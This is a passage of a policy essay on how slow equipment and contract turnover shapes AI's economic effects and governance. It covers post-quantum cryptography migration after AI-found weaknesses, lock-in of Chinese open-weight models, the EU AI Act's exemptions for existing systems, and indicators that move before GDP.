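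Slow contract renewal should hardly change forecasts of AI capability. Laboratories have already reserved much of the computing they will use over the next year or two, and slow renewals at insurers do not change what laboratories can do with it. After that, weaker sales could slow the growth of computing, as in the example of a nine-month delay. The delay would be longer if a takeoff needed new chip factories, power plants and robots, because AI would then have to spread through the industries that build them. Pushing back a GDP forecast is therefore a poor reason to expect dangerous capabilities later, and Jones warns that weak links may even speed up the risks while slowing the benefits.

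## The timing of governance

If AI can become dangerous before it raises economic output much, governments may have to deal with the dangers while the economy still looks normal. Slow turnover could give them years to learn how AI behaves in use, but it could also slow their response, because the computers, contracts and laws they need to change turn over slowly too.

### Slow adoption as time to adapt

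Narayanan and Kapoor take the hopeful view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that a long chain of events separates a better AI model from its effects on society, so individuals, firms and governments have many chances to shape those effects and need to worry less about how fast models improve. They want policy to aim for resilience, the ability to adjust quickly to unforeseen effects.

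Past forecasts give them some support. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, predicted the next few years of AI technology very accurately, but he has conceded that his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong.

Slow turnover makes adjustment easier because problems can be discovered while few people are exposed to them. Suppose an AI product has a serious fault that shows up only after two years of use, and buyers choose that product at every decision. If 10 percent of the stock comes up for a decision each year, 18 percent has switched to it by the time the fault is noticed. At 30 percent a year, 45 percent has switched.

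This protection is weaker for AI that customers use over the internet. A supplier can change its model for all its customers on the same day, so a new fault would reach everyone at once. The supplier could also withdraw the faulty version just as quickly, which the maker of a faulty scanner often can't do.

The extra time also depends partly on policy. *Lab vs. Life* reduces the slow-adoption thesis to a prediction that no fast path leads to AI general enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice to keep humans in charge and keep investing in safety, however tempting the alternative. Countries with little regulation, or companies that ignore the rules as Uber ignored taxi laws, could outcompete everyone who makes that choice. A government that relaxes its safety checks to speed up adoption therefore gives up some of its time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that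 they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems start to improve themselves.

### Harms that need not wait

Jones argues that the weak links that delay AI's benefits may make its risks arrive sooner, because damaging one essential task can do great harm even though improving one adds little. In his examples, a criminal or terrorist uses an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

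The growth model he built with Tonetti can show how lopsided this is. If the tasks behind a share s of GDP rise or fall to x times their old output, and nothing else changes, GDP is multiplied by

(1 − s + s·x^(−(1−σ)/σ))^(−σ/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.3 and software at 2 percent of GDP, as before, unlimited software adds only about 1 percent to GDP. Halving software output lowers GDP by about 3 percent, and losing nine-tenths of it lowers GDP by about half. Jones and Tonetti built the model to study long-run growth, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a week's outage, after which firms can catch up. But breaking a weak link can still lower GDP far more than improving it can raise it.

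Attackers can also adopt AI faster than their targets can. A criminal group can start using a better model within a day, because it has no contract to wait out, no compliance department to persuade and no customers to win. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter called for urgent work to protect critical infrastructure, including hospitals and water plants. Many of these companies sell AI or security products, so they have an interest in raising the alarm. But hospitals keep a record system for ten years or more, so even if the attacks come several years later than warned, the usual replacement schedule would be too slow for many of them.

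Defenders don't always have to replace old systems. A hospital can add monitoring software to one, and its supplier can use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers find them. Overlays therefore speed up defence as well as adoption. They help much less when the flaw is in something built permanently into the equipment, as some cryptography is.

### Replacing cryptography that is already installed

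Cryptography keeps online messages secret and proves who sent them. Much of it, including the widely used RSA and elliptic-curve methods, depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A large enough quantum computer could break these methods, so governments and companies have been planning for years to replace them with *post-quantum* algorithms, which rest on different mathematics.

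On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the new American standards were unaffected. According to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk.

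Three days earlier, the NSA (2026), the American signals-intelligence agency, had advised operators of national security systems to speed up the change immediately. The same day, eight large technology companies backed the government's call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), but set no common deadline. The table's dates for federal agencies and contractors come from the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order signed in June. The purchasing rule and Google's target come from Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

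| Who | What changes | When |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases must be quantum-resistant | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems, the critical ones sooner | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| Other high-value federal systems | How computers agree on secret keys | End of 2030 |
| Federal contractors, under a planned rule | Compliance with federal cryptography standards | End of 2030 |
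| Other high-value federal systems | Digital signatures | End of 2031 |

Old equipment is much of the reason these dates are years away. Many devices use a built-in signature method to check that their software is genuine. The NSA warns that this method may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so owners have to ask for the new method when they buy.

Suppose an agency's network devices last ten years, cannot be updated to use a new signature method, and entered service in equal numbers each year. If the agency buys only quantum-resistant devices from January 2027, half the old ones will still be running at the end of 2031, the deadline for signatures. To meet the deadline, it would have to replace them up to five years early. Even if it had started in August 2024, when the new standards became final, the last old device would have run until 2034.

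Even changes that need no new hardware take time. *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), from the think tank R Street Institute, points out that the NSA's steps would take months or years, and that some must follow others. For example, an agency can't issue new certificates, which prove a computer's identity, until it sets up new authorities to vouch for them. In September only 16 post-quantum products had the certification that federal buyers need. The institute reads "immediate" as an instruction to start at once, and it expects outages if agencies try to finish at once.

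Attackers can meanwhile store encrypted messages and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca showed that some data will become readable too soon if x + y > z, where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years the migration takes and z is the number of years until attackers can break the old method. If medical records must stay private for ten years, the migration takes four years and an attack becomes possible after eight, the last records sent under the old method would be readable for six of their ten years. AI can shorten z without warning, while y depends largely on the installed stock.

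The episode also bears on whether pressure speeds up turnover. Once Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the weaknesses, they brought their own migration forward from "several years out" to about half a year away. This is still only a plan, and they may find it easier to carry out than a bank or an electricity grid would, since they are young companies whose systems are mostly software. They also know how serious the weaknesses are, while everyone else has to decide how much to spend without that knowledge because the two companies are withholding their methods.

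A flaw is much easier to fix if someone finds it before the product is installed. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude had significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. No production system used HAWK, so nobody had to replace anything. Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was already choosing replacements. Green made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems cryptographers rely on.

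That exception matters because, just before the NSA's announcement, Anthropic published papers that weaken the mathematics behind two of the new standards, though without a practical attack. Otto linked the announcement to those papers, but the two companies later said the weaknesses they had reported to the government were unrelated. Because the new standards could also need replacing, the NSA wants buyers to choose equipment with enough spare memory and processing power for future algorithms. Such equipment costs more to buy but makes the next change cheaper.

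### Lock-in and the moments when buyers have leverage

AI systems can also become old equipment that is hard to replace. In November 2026 the chairmen of two US House committees reported on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, citing Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. They warned that if the models take root, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

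The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its report with the House's committee on China, compares the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to provide about $5 billion to help them remove it.

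A model is usually easier to remove than a radio on a mast, unless a company has built it deeply into its products. But a downloaded model has no contract or expiry date, so nothing prompts its owner to reconsider it. The committees found that much of the use of these models is hard to track, and one group of their recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". If a government ordered companies to remove certain models, finding them could take up much of the time allowed.

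Buyers have the most leverage before they sign. Suppose a hospital group is choosing an AI system for a five-year contract. Before signing, it can reject any supplier that refuses to report safety incidents. After signing, leaving would cost $6 million ($2 million for the termination fee and $4 million to move to another system), so the supplier can refuse any request worth less than that to the group. At renewal the group no longer faces the fee but would still have to pay for the move, so it recovers only part of its leverage.

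Buyers should therefore use their leverage at the start to make the second decision easier. The contract could let them export their data in a usable form, require notice before the supplier changes the model, and allow them to leave without a fee if the system fails a safety test. Suppliers will charge for some of these terms, but they are likely to charge less while rivals are still bidding.

Renewal cycles matter to regulators too. A rule that exists before firms buy changes what they buy, while a later rule may force them to remove something that works. Governments can also set requirements as buyers, as in the American order's plan to put cryptography standards into federal purchasing rules. A rule that applies at renewal takes effect sooner when contracts are short. Britain's rule on insurance renewal prices reached most home and motor policies within a year because they renew annually,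 whereas a similar rule for five-year contracts would reach only a fifth of them in that time. Where subsidies have led many buyers to purchase at once, as with American hospital records systems, a regulator that misses the renewals may wait a decade for the next ones.

### Rules that reach only new systems

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or prices life and health insurance. Suppliers have to manage the risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices and lifts.

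Article 111 of the Act exempts most high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. When the European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, its draft moved the cut-off for the exemption along with the starting date. Under that draft, a longer delay would also increase the number of exempt systems, because designs that suppliers launch in the meantime would qualify.

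If firms replaced these systems every ten years, at evenly spread dates, a rule that took effect in December 2027 and applied only to new systems would cover half of the systems in use by December 2032 and all of them by December 2037. Coverage could take longer. The Commission explained that once a supplier has lawfully sold one unit of a design, it can keep selling identical units under the exemption. A firm that buys a new system in 2030 could therefore get one the rule does not cover. But suppliers change the design of AI software often, so the exemption may not last long.

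An exemption can also slow turnover. In 1982 the economist Howard Gruenspecht argued that strict emission standards for new cars could keep old, dirty cars on the road longer. In the earlier scrapping example, an owner replaced a machine that cost $60 a unit to run because a new AI-based one had a full cost of $55. If a rule added $10 a unit to the cost of new machines only, the owner would keep the old one. Under the AI Act, a supplier might likewise avoid a significant improvement, even one that made its system safer, because the change would end the exemption.

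The Act's bans on certain uses, such as social scoring, cover old and new systems alike. Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Since developers typically withdraw a model version within a year and a half, most of those models will probably be gone by then. A rule that covered only new models would therefore apply to nearly all models in use within a few years, while the same rule for hospital scanners would take a decade or more to reach most of them. To make a rule work sooner for long-lived systems, legislators have to set a date by which old ones must comply, as the Act does for public authorities, and accept that some owners will have to scrap equipment early.

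### Numbers that move before GDP

AI's share of new contract decisions changes before its share of all existing contracts, so governments can watch new decisions for early signs of AI's economic effects. Suppose a fifth of the contracts for some service come up each year, and AI goes from winning none of them to winning half. After a year, AI has 10 percent of all the contracts. If the service makes up 1 percent of GDP and AI raises its output by a fifth, GDP is only 0.02 percent higher, which is far too little to notice, even though anyone selling a new contract already faces a very different market.

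The triggers in the table are illustrations. A government would need to set its own, sector by sector, from several years of data.

| Indicator | Possible trigger | What could cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| New contracts | AI wins a quarter of renewals | Sellers relabel ordinary software as AI |
| Hiring | Hiring of beginners in jobs exposed to AI falls 15 percent relative to other jobs | A slump that hits technology firms first |
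| Equipment orders | A third of new trucks or machine tools on order can run without an operator | Buyers order early to use a tax break |
| Early terminations | Twice the usual share of contracts ends before expiry | A large supplier fails or raises its prices |

Early terminations would be the most alarming of these signs, because a wave of them would mean that AI's economic impact was coming faster than forecasts based on ordinary turnover rates had predicted.

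Governments already collect some of this information. The United States publishes monthly figures on hiring and on manufacturers' orders, though the orders figures don't separate AI-run machines from others. Public bodies could start by recording the length of each new contract they sign, whether AI does the work and whether the contract ends early. Private contracts are harder to track. Listed software companies publish their remaining performance obligations, but these figures combine old and new contracts and don't show why the total changes.

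The main objection is that flows are noisy. If a survey covers 400 renewals a quarter and AI's true share is 10 percent, chance alone will usually put the measured share between 7 and 13 percent. Real data would vary more, since renewals bunch at certain times of year. Hiring also falls in every recession, which is partly why economists still disagree about how much of the recent fall in junior hiring is due to AI.

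A government can reduce false alarms by waiting for confirmation. If a trigger has a 10 percent chance of going off by mistake in any quarter, it will give at least one false alarm in about a third of years. If officials act only after two quarters in a row, that falls to about 4 percent of years, but they respond three months later. Waiting helps less when the cause of the error persists, as a recession does, so a government can also compare exposed jobs with unexposed ones and require two different indicators to agree.

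The response can also depend on the strength of the evidence. One noisy signal could justify cheap steps that are easy to reverse, such as a larger survey, draft legislation or a review of unemployment insurance. Expensive steps, such as new taxes or long-term wage support, could wait until employment starts to change. Acting early would waste some officials' time if the signal were false, but if it were true, the government would have perhaps a year or two more to prepare than if it had waited for the unemployment rate to rise.

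None of these indicators would have warned of the weaknesses in cryptography, which Anthropic and OpenAI found by testing models before release. Governments that want warning of misuse therefore need triggers tied to what models can do, and rules on whom a developer must tell and how soon. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their project for testing AI agents into an early-warning system that would show when agents have crossed the capability thresholds for large effects in particular fields. They expect that crossing some thresholds will have little effect because other barriers remain, and they accept that this would be a much harder test of their theory than anything so far.
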